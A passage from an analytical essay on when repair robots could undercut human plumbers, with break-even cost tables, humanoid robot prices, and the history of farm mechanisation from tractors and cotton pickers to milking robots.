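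This reply is convincing for tasks in which a pause does no harm and a failure is obvious immediately, such as clearing a drain from an outdoor manhole. For these, the robot may need fewer hours than self-driving cars did. The reply is much weaker for gas fittings, old wiring and joints that will soon be plastered over, because the robot can't always stop safely and may not learn of its mistake until long after it has left. Robots will probably take longer to do this work without a person on site than Waymo took to get from its first tests to its present service.

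## What a robot repair visit costs

A repair firm with a reliable enough robot still has to decide whether to send the robot or a plumber. It needs to compare the cost of a completed job rather than hourly rates, because the customer wants the leak fixed, and a robot may be slow or may leave the job for somebody else to finish.

### Adding up one job

Let *F* be the yearly cost of the robot, its vehicle and its support, and *n* the number of jobs it attempts in a year. Each job also costs *t* for travel and *s* for remote supervision. With probability *q* the robot fails and the firm sends a person, at a cost of *H*. The average cost of a completed job is then:

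*C* = *F*/*n* + *t* + *s* + *qH*

The figures here are illustrative. The robot costs $60,000 a year, plus $25 for travel and $20 for supervision on each job. It fails at one job in five, and a human visit costs $200.

| Part of the cost | At 1,000 jobs a year | At 250 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the yearly cost | $60 | $240 |
| Travel | $25 | $25 |
| Supervision | $20 | $20 |
| Human visits after failures | $40 | $40 |
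| **Total** | **$145** | **$325** |

The robot costs $55 less per job than the plumber if it does four jobs every working day, but $125 more if it does only one. The whole difference comes from utilisation, the share of a machine's available time spent on paid work.

The break-even point is where *C* equals *H*, which gives *n* = *F* ÷ (*H* − *t* − *s* − *qH*). Here that is 60,000 ÷ 115, or about 520 jobs a year.

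The answer is very sensitive to what a person costs. If a human visit costs $400, the robot breaks even at about 220 jobs, and if it costs $100, at about 1,700. If a plumber charges $50, the robot can't win at any number of jobs unless travel and supervision are cheaper there too. (Repairers' wages may themselves change as other work is automated.)

### A cheaper robot or a more reliable one

The next table gives the number of jobs a year needed to break even, with travel, supervision and the human visit unchanged.

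| Failure rate | $30,000 a year | $60,000 a year | $120,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 194 | 387 | 774 |
| 10% | 222 | 444 | 889 |
| 20% | 261 | 522 | 1,043 |
| 30% | 316 | 632 | 1,263 |
| 60% | 857 | 1,714 | 3,429 |

Halving the yearly cost always halves the break-even point, but the effect of halving the failure rate depends on where it starts. Going from 60% to 30% cuts the break-even point by 63%, while going from 20% to 10% cuts it by only 15%. Halving the failure rate therefore helps more than halving the cost when a robot fails often, but less once it is fairly reliable. A robot that fails more than about 78% of the time loses money even if the firm gets it free.

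This assumes that a failure costs only a wasted trip, but a robot that cracks a pipe also leaves the plumber with more work. If each failure also does $500 of damage, the 20% failure rate adds $140 to every job instead of $40, and the break-even point rises from 520 jobs to 4,000, which is more than a firm could do in a year with one robot. For a blocked outdoor drain, where a failed attempt usually leaves things as they were, the first table is about right. For a corroded joint behind plaster, the firm needs a much lower failure rate before the price matters.

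### Real prices in 2026

The best public figures come from Agility Robotics, whose humanoid robot, Digit, carries plastic boxes around warehouses. Agility leases Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, according to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026). Over a five-year life, that is $107,000 a year, which Rojas works out to $51 an hour for one 40-hour shift a week, or $17 for two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Agility compares this with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, so a customer has to run the robot about 68 hours a week before it is cheaper than the worker.

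Other published estimates go as low as $2 an hour. According to Minevich, that figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers running costs such as energy and maintenance but not the purchase or lease. JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12 an hour, but also that it takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would double the cost of the same output.

Agility's hourly comparison assumes that Digit works as fast as a person, but the company hasn't published how many totes the robot moves in an hour. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) roughly estimates Digit's speed from one warehouse in Georgia, where Digit robots moved 100,000 totes in about 17 months. That averages 196 a day for the whole site, roughly what one person could do in a shift. If a Digit does a fifth of a person's work in an hour, each tote costs 2.3 times as much to move as with a human worker, even if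 the robot runs 20 hours a day. The estimate may understate Digit's speed, since the warehouse might not have given the robots more totes to move.

Chinese humanoids are far cheaper to buy. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) lists Astribot's T1, an industrial model, from 89,900 yuan (about $13,300). TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports that EngineAI, a Shenzhen manufacturer, puts the cost of a humanoid that can do practical tasks below 100,000 yuan. Unitree's R1 starts at 29,900 yuan, down from the 39,900 yuan reported in Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026).

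The prices of the cheapest robots are a poor guide to the price of a repair robot. The Bumi costs 9,998 yuan, but it is 94 centimetres tall and weighs 12 kilograms, so it would lift itself off the floor if it pulled on a pipe wrench as hard as a plumber does.

Putting these prices into the formula requires splitting the $60,000, here assumed to be $20,000 for the robot, $10,000 for its software and upkeep, and $30,000 for the vehicle, insurance and other support. The price of Digit's lease replaces the first two amounts, because the lease includes software and maintenance. The T1's price replaces only the first, at about $2,700 a year over five years. Neither robot can fix a pipe, so the table shows only what a repair robot at those prices would have to achieve.

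| Robot | Total yearly cost | Jobs a year to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Priced like a leased Digit | $137,000 | 1,190 |
| Illustrative robot | $60,000 | 520 |
| Priced like Astribot's T1 | $42,700 | 370 |
| Free robot | $40,000 | 350 |

Going from an American lease to a Chinese list price lowers the break-even point by more than two thirds. An even cheaper robot would lower it almost no further, because the van and the support cost the same regardless of the robot's price.

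### How many jobs fit into a year

A warehouse can run a robot overnight, but few householders want repairs done at night. If a repair robot can work in homes ten hours a day, 250 days a year, it works 2,500 hours a year. Spread over those hours, Digit's lease comes to about $43 an hour, well above Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a human worker.

Those hours also have to cover driving. Speed matters more here than in Epoch AI's review, because a robot that works in homes can't make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day. If a plumber takes 90 minutes for a repair and drives half an hour between jobs, a robot working at a third of the plumber's speed needs five hours per job, including the drive. It can do 500 jobs a year, just short of the 520 it needs.

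Slow work also makes supervision more expensive. If one remote worker at $30.50 an hour supervises four robots, five hours of supervision cost $38 instead of $20. The break-even point rises to about 620 jobs, which is more than the robot can complete even with unlimited demand. At a plumber's speed, the same robot could do 1,250 jobs a year for about $128 each. A slow robot might still break even in offices and schools that are empty at night, years before it does in homes.

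The $25 travel figure assumes a driverless van, or one driver who drops several robots at different houses. If the driver has to wait outside, the firm pays someone for all five hours, and the work no longer counts as automated.

Demand for repairs is also uneven. A robot fleet large enough for the week after a hard frost would sit idle for much of the summer, when plumbers can do other work such as fitting bathrooms.

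### Why small factories own so few robots

A factory is a much easier place for a robot to work than a house, but small factories have bought very few robots. *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), by Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of MIT, examines this problem. Berger's research project visited 34 companies with 500 employees or fewer in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. The team included a roboticist "because we expected to find robots", said Anna Waldman-Brown, who worked on the project. Only one company had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, and a Japanese multinational had acquired it and paid for them, according to Lincoln Daily News' *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*. The other Ohio plants had bought one robot between them.

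Armstrong told a conference in 2022 that slightly under 10% of American manufacturers had industrial robots. MIT Sloan reports that he blamed the robots' design limits, problems with the workforce and the cost of integration. Integration means fitting the robot into the work around it, with grippers, guards, programming and changes to the production line. In another MIT Sloan article, MIT roboticist Julie Shah says integration costs four to five times the price of the robot. If she is right, the robot is only 17% to 20% of the total cost, and halving its price would cut that total by 10% at most.

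Shah adds that even small changes to a line are often slow and expensive, and small firms usually have to pay outsiders to make them. In Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*, a copy of the same news story, Ryan Kelly of the Association for Manufacturing Technology says there is plenty of software that makes robots easier to program but "not nearly enough people to do that work". A plant that makes one part for years pays for integration once, while one that makes 200 parts in short runs pays for some of it repeatedly. A repair firm would have to pay for some of it again at every house, because each house is different.

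That argument is weaker for robots that learn from examples or take spoken instructions. Agility's deployment fee is about 5% of what a customer pays over five years, far less than four or five times the price of the machine. But Digit does a narrow job in buildings with flat floors, and the fee may not include the customer's own staff time.

### When feasible automation doesn't pay

The same calculation has kept firms from adopting software that doesn't have to travel to a job. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks American businesses would find worth automating with computer vision. They identified 414 tasks that involve looking at something and judging it, surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would need to be, then estimated the cost of building one and running it for five years. At the prices of the time, the tasks worth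 automating accounted for only 23% of the wages that businesses paid for vision work.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking food quality, so a camera that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The technology works, but the system would cost much more than that, so the bakery is too small to justify it. They define the minimum viable scale as the point at which the machine's average cost equals the human's. For the illustrative robot, that scale is 520 jobs a year.

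They also found that the cost of a system climbs steeply as the required accuracy rises. Variety raises the cost too. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures variety by counting the separate judgements a vision task needs and the possible answers to each. One task in the paper takes 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while a zoologist identifying animals may make a single judgement with 500. Repairing an old leak involves many judgements, several with many possible answers.

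In 2026, the baker in this example can photograph the flour and ask a general-purpose model about it for pennies, because millions of other users share the cost of building the model. Svanberg and colleagues expected something like this, and calculated that services shared between firms would make more tasks worth automating. Robots can share software in the same way, but as 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, somebody has to build, install and maintain each robot's body.

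### One rare repair or many common ones

A robot built for one kind of repair is in the same position as the bakery. Suppose it only fixes corroded pipes behind walls, in a town of 5,000 households. If each household has such a leak once every thirty years, the town has about 167 a year. Even if every owner chose the robot, a repair would cost about $445, more than twice the plumber's price. The firm would need nearly 16,000 households within reach to break even, or about 47,000 if the robot could fix only a third of the leaks.

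Large cities have enough leaky pipes for that. But having rare jobs spread over a wide area worsens every term of the formula for a specialised machine. The machine sits idle, travels further to each job, and collects few recordings to learn from, so its failure rate stays high. Specialised machines do much better with work like sorting parcels, where the same task arrives at the same spot all day.

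Plumbers avoid the problem by doing many kinds of repair, from leaks to boilers, so no single kind has to cover the cost of the van. A robot that could do ten kinds of household repair, each as common as the leak, would have 1,667 possible jobs a year in the same small town. If it did 1,250 of them, it could cost twice as much as the specialised robot and still be slightly cheaper than the plumber, at about $181 a job.

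In that calculation, the general-purpose robot works at a plumber's speed and has the same 20% failure rate in all ten trades. This is optimistic, because general-purpose machines are often worse at each task than specialized ones. If the robot failed 30% of the time, the cost would pass $200 and the plumber would again be cheaper.

The economics change much more with a household robot that other chores have already paid for. The only costs left in the formula are $20 of supervision and the chance of calling a plumber anyway. If failed attempts do no harm, it would be worth letting the robot try even if it failed nine times in ten. If each failure causes $500 of damage, the highest acceptable failure rate drops to about one in four. Household robots may therefore take over tightening loose taps and unblocking sinks long before it makes sense to let them cut into a wall.

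### Slow or fast falls in the price of hardware

Anthropic's estimate that robots will need 40 years to compete for 10% of job tasks is based on prices falling about 3% a year. Nakamura notes that the study's faster scenarios held wages and the content of jobs fixed. People who expect prices to fall much faster can point to China as evidence.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Fall per year |
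|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of Unitree's humanoids | 593,000 yuan (2023) | 167,000 yuan (early to late 2025) | 47% |
| Cost of making them | 73,200 yuan (2023) | 62,200 yuan (2025) | 8% |
| Cost of making Unitree's four-legged robots | 22,300 yuan (2022) | 12,100 yuan (2025) | 18% |
| Cost of a humanoid across Chinese industry | about 150,000 yuan (2025) | 100,000 yuan (early 2026) | 33% |

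The humanoid prices come from China Daily, and the figures for four-legged robots and the whole industry come from 扶 (2026), *人形机器人万元机时代来了*. The steep fall in Unitree's average humanoid price is a bad basis for a forecast. The company sold its humanoids for eight times what they cost to make in 2023 and for less than three times by 2025, so most of the drop came out of its margin, which it can't keep cutting like that for long. Smaller models probably account for some of the fall in both price and cost.

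Production costs are a better guide, and all of them have fallen faster than 3% a year. Higher volume should lower them further. Chinese firms shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025 and may make 100,000 to 200,000 in 2026. If few existed before 2025, the total ever built would double at least three times in 2026, and a 20% saving per doubling would halve the cost. Later doublings will take longer. Still, the evidence on light humanoids favors a fast decline, and 3% a year looks much too slow for them. It may be less wrong for robots strong enough to free a seized joint, since cheap motors for a 12-kilogram machine do little to reduce the cost of stronger ones.

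Early buyers also lose money when prices fall quickly. Early Chinese humanoids that cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan now sell second-hand for 30,000 to 60,000, 扶 reports. An owner who paid 800,000 yuan and resold for 60,000 two years later lost about $55,000 a year, nearly as much as the entire yearly cost in the illustrative example. Renting avoids that risk. Daily rents for humanoids in China fell from as much as 10,000 yuan in 2025 to between 800 and 1,500 in May 2026, or about $120 to $220. At two repairs a day, that rent would add $60 to $110 to the cost of each repair.

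The dispute about hardware prices matters less for a repair visit than either side might expect. In the illustrative budget, the robot accounts for $20,000 of the $60,000. After ten years, its cost would drop to about $14,700 if prices fell 3% a year, or about $2,100 if they fell 20% a year, a sevenfold difference. But the firm would need 476 jobs a year to break even in the first case and 366 in the second, a difference of only 30%, because the van, insurance and support would cost the same in both. Halving those other costs would help the firm as much as getting the $20,000 robot for free.

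## Farm and grounds work: what was mechanised and what was not

Farmers have compared the cost of machines with the cost of workers for more than a century, so farming has the longest record of machines entering outdoor work. Most of that record is of mechanisation rather than automation. A tractor lets one person plough a field that once needed several people and their horses, but that person still has to drive it. The record is therefore better evidence of how long useful machines take to spread than of when the work stops needing people.

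| Machine | First sold | Wide use | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 1902 | spread nearly complete by 1960 | no use among row crops until 1925; low farm wages until the 1940s |
| Cotton picker | 1948, after patents from 1850 | 90% of the US crop by about 1967 | uneven ripening, weeds and rain |
| Processing-tomato harvester | by 1961 | 70% of California's crop in 1966 | soft fruit that ripened unevenly; plentiful labour |
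| Milking robot | 1992 | still a minority of farms in most countries | price and the cost of rebuilding barns |

### The tractor and the cotton picker

The first petrol tractors weighed nine tonnes or more, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. By the time Ford launched its small Fordson during the First World War, typical weights had fallen to between one and three tonnes and prices to under $1,000. These tractors ploughed well but were too low to pass over growing corn or cotton without crushing it.

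Early tractors were a poor purchase on many farms because they could do only some of the work. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that tractors could do 77% of field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining jobs, and could run the whole farm with five or six horses and no tractor, so the tractor replaced two horses at most.

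International Harvester solved this in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high ground clearance and adjustable wheels. Its executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, which survived on money the company's president had set aside. Using county records, Gross found that from 1925 to 1930 tractors spread faster in counties with more wheat, and from 1930 to 1940 in counties with more corn.

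A repair robot that can do only ten of the twelve tasks in fixing a leak is much like the Fordson on a corn farm. It could become worth buying quite suddenly once it can do the last two.

Economists disagree about how much this kind of explanation is needed to account for the slow spread of tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, point out that tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought far more of them. They attribute the slow start to continuing improvements in tractors and to low farm wages, which kept horses cheap to work with. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the change as a problem of replacing equipment, since a farmer with healthy horses had already paid for them. They conclude that the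 change was much faster than most historians thought.

These accounts are fairly compatible. National wages can explain why sales rose rapidly everywhere after 1940, though not why wheat counties mechanised first.

The cotton picker took much longer to reach the market. Inventors filed more than 1,800 patents for cotton harvesting in the century after 1850, according to Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. Early machines failed because the bolls, the fluffy seed heads, ripen at different times, as Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* explains. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) says commercial-scale machine picking became technically feasible in the 1920s. It took another two decades to become practical for many farmers, who first needed plants whose bolls opened more evenly, chemicals to keep weeds out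 of the harvest, and gins (the machines that separate fibre from seed) that could handle machine-picked cotton.

Cotton picking mechanised quickly after International Harvester began commercial production of mechanical pickers in 1948. Heinicke and Grove (2008), in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, found that machines picked 10% of the US crop by 1951 and 90% about 16 years later. They cite a survey of 265 technologies in which the same rise, from 10% to 90%, took an average of 41 years. Dry western states started first, partly because a machine there could work four times as many hours in a season as in the rainy South. The Southeast did not reach 10% until 1960, but reached 90% nine years later.

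Machines took over cotton picking within a generation of 1940, even though a forecaster that year could have cited ninety years of failed patents as evidence that people would go on doing it indefinitely. This is a reason to be careful about arguing that robots won't do plumbing because they never have.

### How California's tomato harvest changed

The tomato harvester is the clearest case of people changing the work to suit a machine. In 1942 Jack Hanna, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, saw the need for tomatoes that ripened together and could survive rough handling, according to Invention & Technology's *Hanna, Jack*. In 1949 he joined the engineer Coby Lorenzen to develop a machine and a tomato in parallel. According to UC Davis, the tomato had to resist damage, come off the vine easily and ripen uniformly.

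Uniform ripening mattered most, because the tomato harvester cuts the whole plant at ground level, lifts it and shakes off the fruit. This destroys the vine, so the machine can't come back a week later for the green tomatoes as a hand picker can. Growers also had to lay out long, level, evenly planted beds and time the watering so that a whole field was ready on the same day.

Blackwelder, a small Californian manufacturer, had a commercial tomato harvester by 1961 and recommended Hanna's VF145 variety for it. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) gives the figures for what followed.

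| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of the crop picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1970 | – | 99.9% |

Between 1965 and 1966 the number of machines doubled and their share of the crop more than tripled, so the average machine picked much more.

Labour supply explains much of the timing. From 1942 to 1964, Mexican workers came to the United States for seasonal farm jobs under the bracero programme, a series of agreements between the two countries. By 1963 tomato growers had heard rumours that the programme would end, and they feared losing 80% of their pickers, according to UC Davis. The harvester was nearly ready but still unreliable.

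According to Invention & Technology's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester*, the machine halved the cost of harvesting, and tomato acreage grew. Small growers fared badly, and by 1971 the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82%.

Even so, tomato harvesting is still mechanised rather than economically automated. The early machines carried a crew to sort the fruit, and only about doubled what each worker could harvest. Electronic sorters later reduced that crew, but the American Society for Horticultural Science (ASHS) reported in 2010, half a century after the first commercial machines, that each machine still carried two to four people to sort the fruit.

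### What happened when the bracero workers left

The US government ended the bracero programme partly to raise wages and create jobs for American farm workers. Nearly half a million seasonal workers lost access to US farms, which gave Clemens, Lewis and Postel an unusually good test of whether farms mechanise when labour is scarce.

They searched government and presidential archives for the number of braceros in each state, which nobody had compiled before. Braceros made up more than 20% of seasonal farm labour in six states, including California and Texas, and there they averaged about a third. Other states had only a few, or none. If losing the braceros raised wages, wages should have risen more after 1964 in the states that had relied on them most. For a state *s* at time *t*, the model is:

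*y*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ + *b*ₜ + *γ* (*D*ₜ × *m*ₛ) + *e*ₛₜ

Here *y* is the farm wage or the number of American seasonal workers, *a* accounts for lasting differences between states, and *b* accounts for nationwide changes. *D* is 0 before 1965 and 1 afterwards, *m* is the Mexican share of the state's seasonal farm labour in 1955, and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is *γ*, the extra change in states that lost more workers.

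Standard economic theory predicts that a state losing braceros who made up 30% of its labour would see wages rise by about 12% if farms couldn't adjust, about 3% if they could buy more of the equipment they already used, and not at all if they could also change methods and crops. The data ruled out the 12% and 3% rises. Wages in the states that lost many braceros rose no faster than elsewhere, and Americans didn't take the vacant jobs in any measurable number.

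Clemens and colleagues also checked whether the braceros had stayed illegally. Mexican records show that 179,298 left for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returned. Border arrests barely rose over the next few years.

Farms' responses depended on whether a suitable machine existed. Californian growers bought tomato harvesters at once, while Ohio, which had hardly used braceros, saw no similar jump in adoption. Cotton and sugar-beet farms in the affected states also mechanised faster. Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine, and their production in the affected states fell sharply and stayed low.

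The wage result is supported by much better data than the account of the machines. Records of tomato harvesters survive for only two states, and the sugar-beet series covers only one year after the programme ended. Clemens and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, but the pattern across crops is hard to explain if machines played no part.

A labour shortage speeds up the purchase of a machine that already works. The shortage did not lead anyone to invent a machine that could pick strawberries. A longer one might have, but sixty years later, after many changes in the supply of farm labour, people still pick most strawberries by hand.

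### The crops that people still pick

Strawberries, fresh-market apples and lettuces ripen unevenly, as cotton bolls do, so the picker has to choose which ones to take. A strawberry plant also has to survive the picking, because it will bear fruit for weeks, and a bruised berry is nearly worthless. The tomato harvester of the 1960s worked for tomatoes that would be made into products like ketchup, but not for the delicate ones that people eat fresh, which were about a fifth of the crop.

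Robots can pick strawberries, but speed remains a problem. *Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, 2026) describes the Tiptree farm in Essex, where robots help protect the plants but still can't harvest as quickly as people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a picker earning $20 an hour picks a berry every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, at a cost of about 1.1 cents each. A robot that needs six seconds per berry picks 600 an hour, which would cost $6.67 by hand. If it runs 20 hours a day through a 150-day season, it has to cost less than $20,000 a year to be cheaper than hand picking, including repairs and the person who looks after it. If it also spoils an extra 5% of the berries, each worth five cents, the limit drops to $15,500.

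A second arm or a cheaper robot would help. But the season is short and the pay per berry is tiny, so the margin for error is much smaller than in a repair where a human visit costs $200.

Companies that tried to sell picking robots have struggled. Abundant Robotics, whose machine sucked apples off the tree through a tube, closed in 2021. That year the greenhouse company AppHarvest bought Root AI, which made a robot for picking tomatoes and other greenhouse crops, but AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023. The indoor farming company Bowery bought Traptic, which built a strawberry picker, and shut down in 2024. The failures of AppHarvest and Bowery are better evidence of the cost of indoor farming than of the limits of robot hands. Lettuce robots have mostly stayed in research. Vegebot, which Cambridge engineers tested in 2019, could find and cut an iceberg lettuce in a field, but much more slowly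 than a person.

Two newer projects approach the problem differently. FarmingUK's *Fruit farm trial to test robots for harvest logistics* (2026) reports on a government-backed English project to develop robots that carry fruit picked by people. Carrying trays along a known path is much closer to warehouse work than picking is. Franco's *1,000-pound wheels and robots now farming Dyson strawberries* (2025) describes a farm rebuilt as a glasshouse with 1,225,000 strawberry plants, some of them on giant wheels, with robots among the equipment. Dyson is doing what the tomato growers did, at far greater expense per plant. If picking robots become normal anywhere soon, it will probably be in glasshouses like this one.

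### The milking robot

Of the four machines, the milking robot comes closest to working unattended. A cow walks into a stall when she likes, attracted by feed. The robot washes her teats, finds them, attaches the cups, milks her and lets her out. A robot first milked a cow in 1986, on a Dutch experimental farm, and the first commercial farm installed one in 1992, according to *Unlocking insights*, a review of the research.

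More than thirty years later, the use of milking robots varies widely between countries. The Dutch dairy magazine Melkvee reports that 28% of farms in the Netherlands have them, though the share may be higher by now. In Germany, 50 to 70% of newly installed milking systems are robotic, according to *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*. In South Korea, only 3.3% of dairy farms had milking robots in 2024. In the United States, 6% of milk came from robotic systems in 2021, up from 4% in 2016.

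Counts of milking robots are less reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System*, the source of the Korean figure, gives a world total of about 50,000, with 1%, or 500 robots, outside Europe and Canada. But 6% of the milk from America's roughly nine million dairy cows implies more than half a million robot-milked cows. At about 57 cows per robot, the ratio on a prizewinning Dutch farm described by Melkvee, those cows would need over 9,000 robots. The 1% share, which includes America, must therefore be far too low.

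Milking robots seem to be profitable, so price, the obvious obstacle, may not fully explain why so few American farms have one. In *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States*, McFadden and Raff (2026) estimate that the robots raise a dairy's net returns by 13%, after correcting for differences between the farmers who buy them and those who don't.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* convincingly explains why adoption was highest, at 13%, on farms with 150 to 499 cows. The smallest farms rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them little cash. The largest would have to rebuild their milking parlours, and they already spend very little on labour per litre. Other farms would not necessarily see the average gain of 13% found among those that bought robots.

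Demand also follows the price of milk. The Dutch manufacturer Lely reported that its sales rose 18% in 2025, to €1,014 million, and credited strong milk prices along with demand for its robots. A survey in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, found that labour shortages were a main reason dairies in California and Wisconsin adopted robots, while upfront cost and doubts about long-term benefits discouraged adoption.

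Unpaid labour matters well beyond dairies. Farmers mend much of their own fencing on quiet days, and householders mow their own lawns. Using a robot for this work saves no wages, so manufacturers have to sell it on convenience instead.

### Tractors without drivers, weeders and mowers

Satellite guidance has steered tractors along straight rows for more than twenty years, with a driver in the seat to watch the implement and turn at the end of the field. In January 2022 John Deere presented a tractor that works the soil with nobody aboard. The farmer starts it from a phone and can leave, and it stops if its cameras detect an obstacle. Ploughed land is about the simplest outdoor setting for such a machine. In Californian orchards, one person in a pickup truck can watch up to eight driverless sprayers made by GUSS. A few hundred of these sprayers were in use by 2025. They save most of the labour,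 but someone is still on site.

Carbon Robotics' laser weeder uses cameras to tell weeds from crops and burns the weeds with lasers, up to 200,000 an hour by the company's figure. It does this without human help, but it costs roughly a million dollars and needs a tractor to pull it, usually with a driver.

Farm robots may also pay for themselves without replacing many people. AZoRobotics' *Autonomous Farming Robots Could Cut Costs and Emissions, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the greatest potential benefit comes from using inputs more efficiently. Inputs such as herbicide and fertiliser are a large expense, and a machine that treats each plant separately can use less of them. Most repairs offer no such saving, since a part such as a pipe fitting costs the same whether a plumber or a robot installs it.

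Robot mowers are the only grounds machines that millions of people leave to work unattended. Husqvarna sold its first in 1995. For years the owner had to bury a wire around the lawn, but many newer models navigate by satellite or camera. Basic models cost under a thousand dollars, and those for sports grounds cost many times that. The owner still has to trim the edges, replace the blades and occasionally retrieve the mower when it strays into a flower bed.

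Pruning is further behind because each cut depends on the shape of the plant. Driver-operated machines that trim whole rows of vines to a set height are common. Robots that choose which canes to cut have worked in trials, mostly on vines trained flat along wires.

### Fences, ditches, broken machinery and trees

Upkeep on farms has changed much less than crop work. The scores below compare the two using the six-feature checklist from the hallway leak, on a scale from 0 (easiest for a machine) to 2 (hardest). The scores are judgements, and any of them could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

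| Task | Variety | Access | Touch | Hidden condition | Harm | Little repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milking in a robot stall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** |
| Mending a drip irrigation line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| Picking strawberries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **5** |
| Clearing a ditch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **6** |
| Mending a wire fence | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **7** |
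| Freeing a seized bearing on a harvester | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **10** |
| Taking down a tree beside a house | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **12** |

One of the hardest jobs in irrigation was carrying pipes across the field by hand. From the 1950s onwards, the centre pivot, a long sprinkler arm that drives itself in a circle, made this unnecessary on many farms. Flow meters can now detect a leak, but somebody still has to walk the row, find where an animal has chewed the plastic tube, cut out the damaged piece and push in a connector. This repair is probably the best early candidate for a repair robot on a farm, because the tube and the connector are the same every time, a large farm has many kilometres of tube, and a bad joint only makes a puddle.

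Ditch clearing is mechanised, but a person still drives the excavator or steers the mower along the bank by remote control. Driverless excavators have dug trenches in trials, and in 2023 a team at ETH Zurich showed one that had built a 65-metre dry-stone wall. Maintenance is less predictable, because an old ditch may have a collapsed culvert, an unmapped cable, or a bank too soft to carry the machine.

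Fencing is an example of redesign on the farm itself. A tractor-mounted machine drives in the posts, but a person strains the wire, and a fence flattened by a fallen branch needs a different repair from one a bull has walked through. Some farmers now avoid part of this work with satellite collars, which play a sound and then give a mild shock when an animal nears a line drawn on a phone. The collars suit divisions within a farm much better than the boundary with a main road, where an animal could walk into traffic if its collar's battery ran out.

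Automation has made machinery repair more common. Horses needed a vet and a blacksmith, while a harvester has thousands of moving parts and tends to break in the few weeks when the farmer can't do without it. Its sensors can send a fault code to a dealer, who can supply the right part, but a mechanic still has to reach the broken one through mud and packed straw, and it may have rusted in place. Each milking robot or driverless tractor is another machine that somebody has to come out and fix, usually in a hurry.

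A large tree beside a house gets the maximum score. The climber has to judge how much weight a limb will bear, where it will swing when the rope takes it, and whether the trunk is rotten inside. Wood under tension can pinch the saw or split towards the person holding it, and the climber feels some of this through the saw before it happens. Where a lorry can get close enough, an operator on the ground can use a crane with a grab and a saw on the end, which is much safer. This is mechanisation and remote control, and it doesn't help with an oak in a back garden behind a terrace. Cutting trees along power lines is more repetitive. Tree trimmers have a high exposure score in the index by Sartor and colleagues, but their work on large trees beside houses could well outlast most of the other tasks in the table.

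### How far the crop record applies to repair

Crop work had advantages for mechanisation that repair mostly lacks. Breeders could make tomatoes easier to harvest by machine, an option that doesn't exist for ditches. A machine can repeat the same task thousands of times a day in one field, which keeps it busy and helps its makers find faults quickly. Farmers can also accept some waste, whereas a firm that left 5% of gas fittings leaking would soon be taken to court. White notes that farmers in the humid South bought the cotton picker even though it lost more of the crop than hand pickers did.

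Even with those advantages, the cotton picker took about 19 years to go from commercial production to harvesting 90% of the crop, and milking robots have reached only a minority of farms after more than thirty years. Strawberry picking scores only 5, and people still do it. This suggests that the crop record is an optimistic guide to repair work. Unless robots change, a repair that scores 7 or more is unlikely to pass to machines faster than comparable crop work did.

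Picking berries may be harder to automate profitably than some repairs that look more difficult. A strawberry robot competes with a person who does each pick for about a cent, while a repair robot competes with a visit that may cost hundreds of dollars, so the repair robot can be slower and more expensive and still compete.

The other argument comes from the Farmall, the first tractor that could work in most crops. Every other crop machine did one job, and each took decades to develop separately. If a single design of general-purpose robot could do many kinds of repair, the tractor's history would be a closer comparison than that of the cotton picker or the tomato harvester. It took 23 years from the first tractor sale to the Farmall, and tractors took another 35 to finish spreading, although low wages, a depression and a war all slowed them down.

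## Roads, railways, pipes and power lines: what machines do now

A railway has about 1,600 similar sleepers per kilometre, and an old gas main has a joint every few metres. Public networks are therefore more repetitive than the inside of an old house, and machines have done better on them, though only at some of the work.

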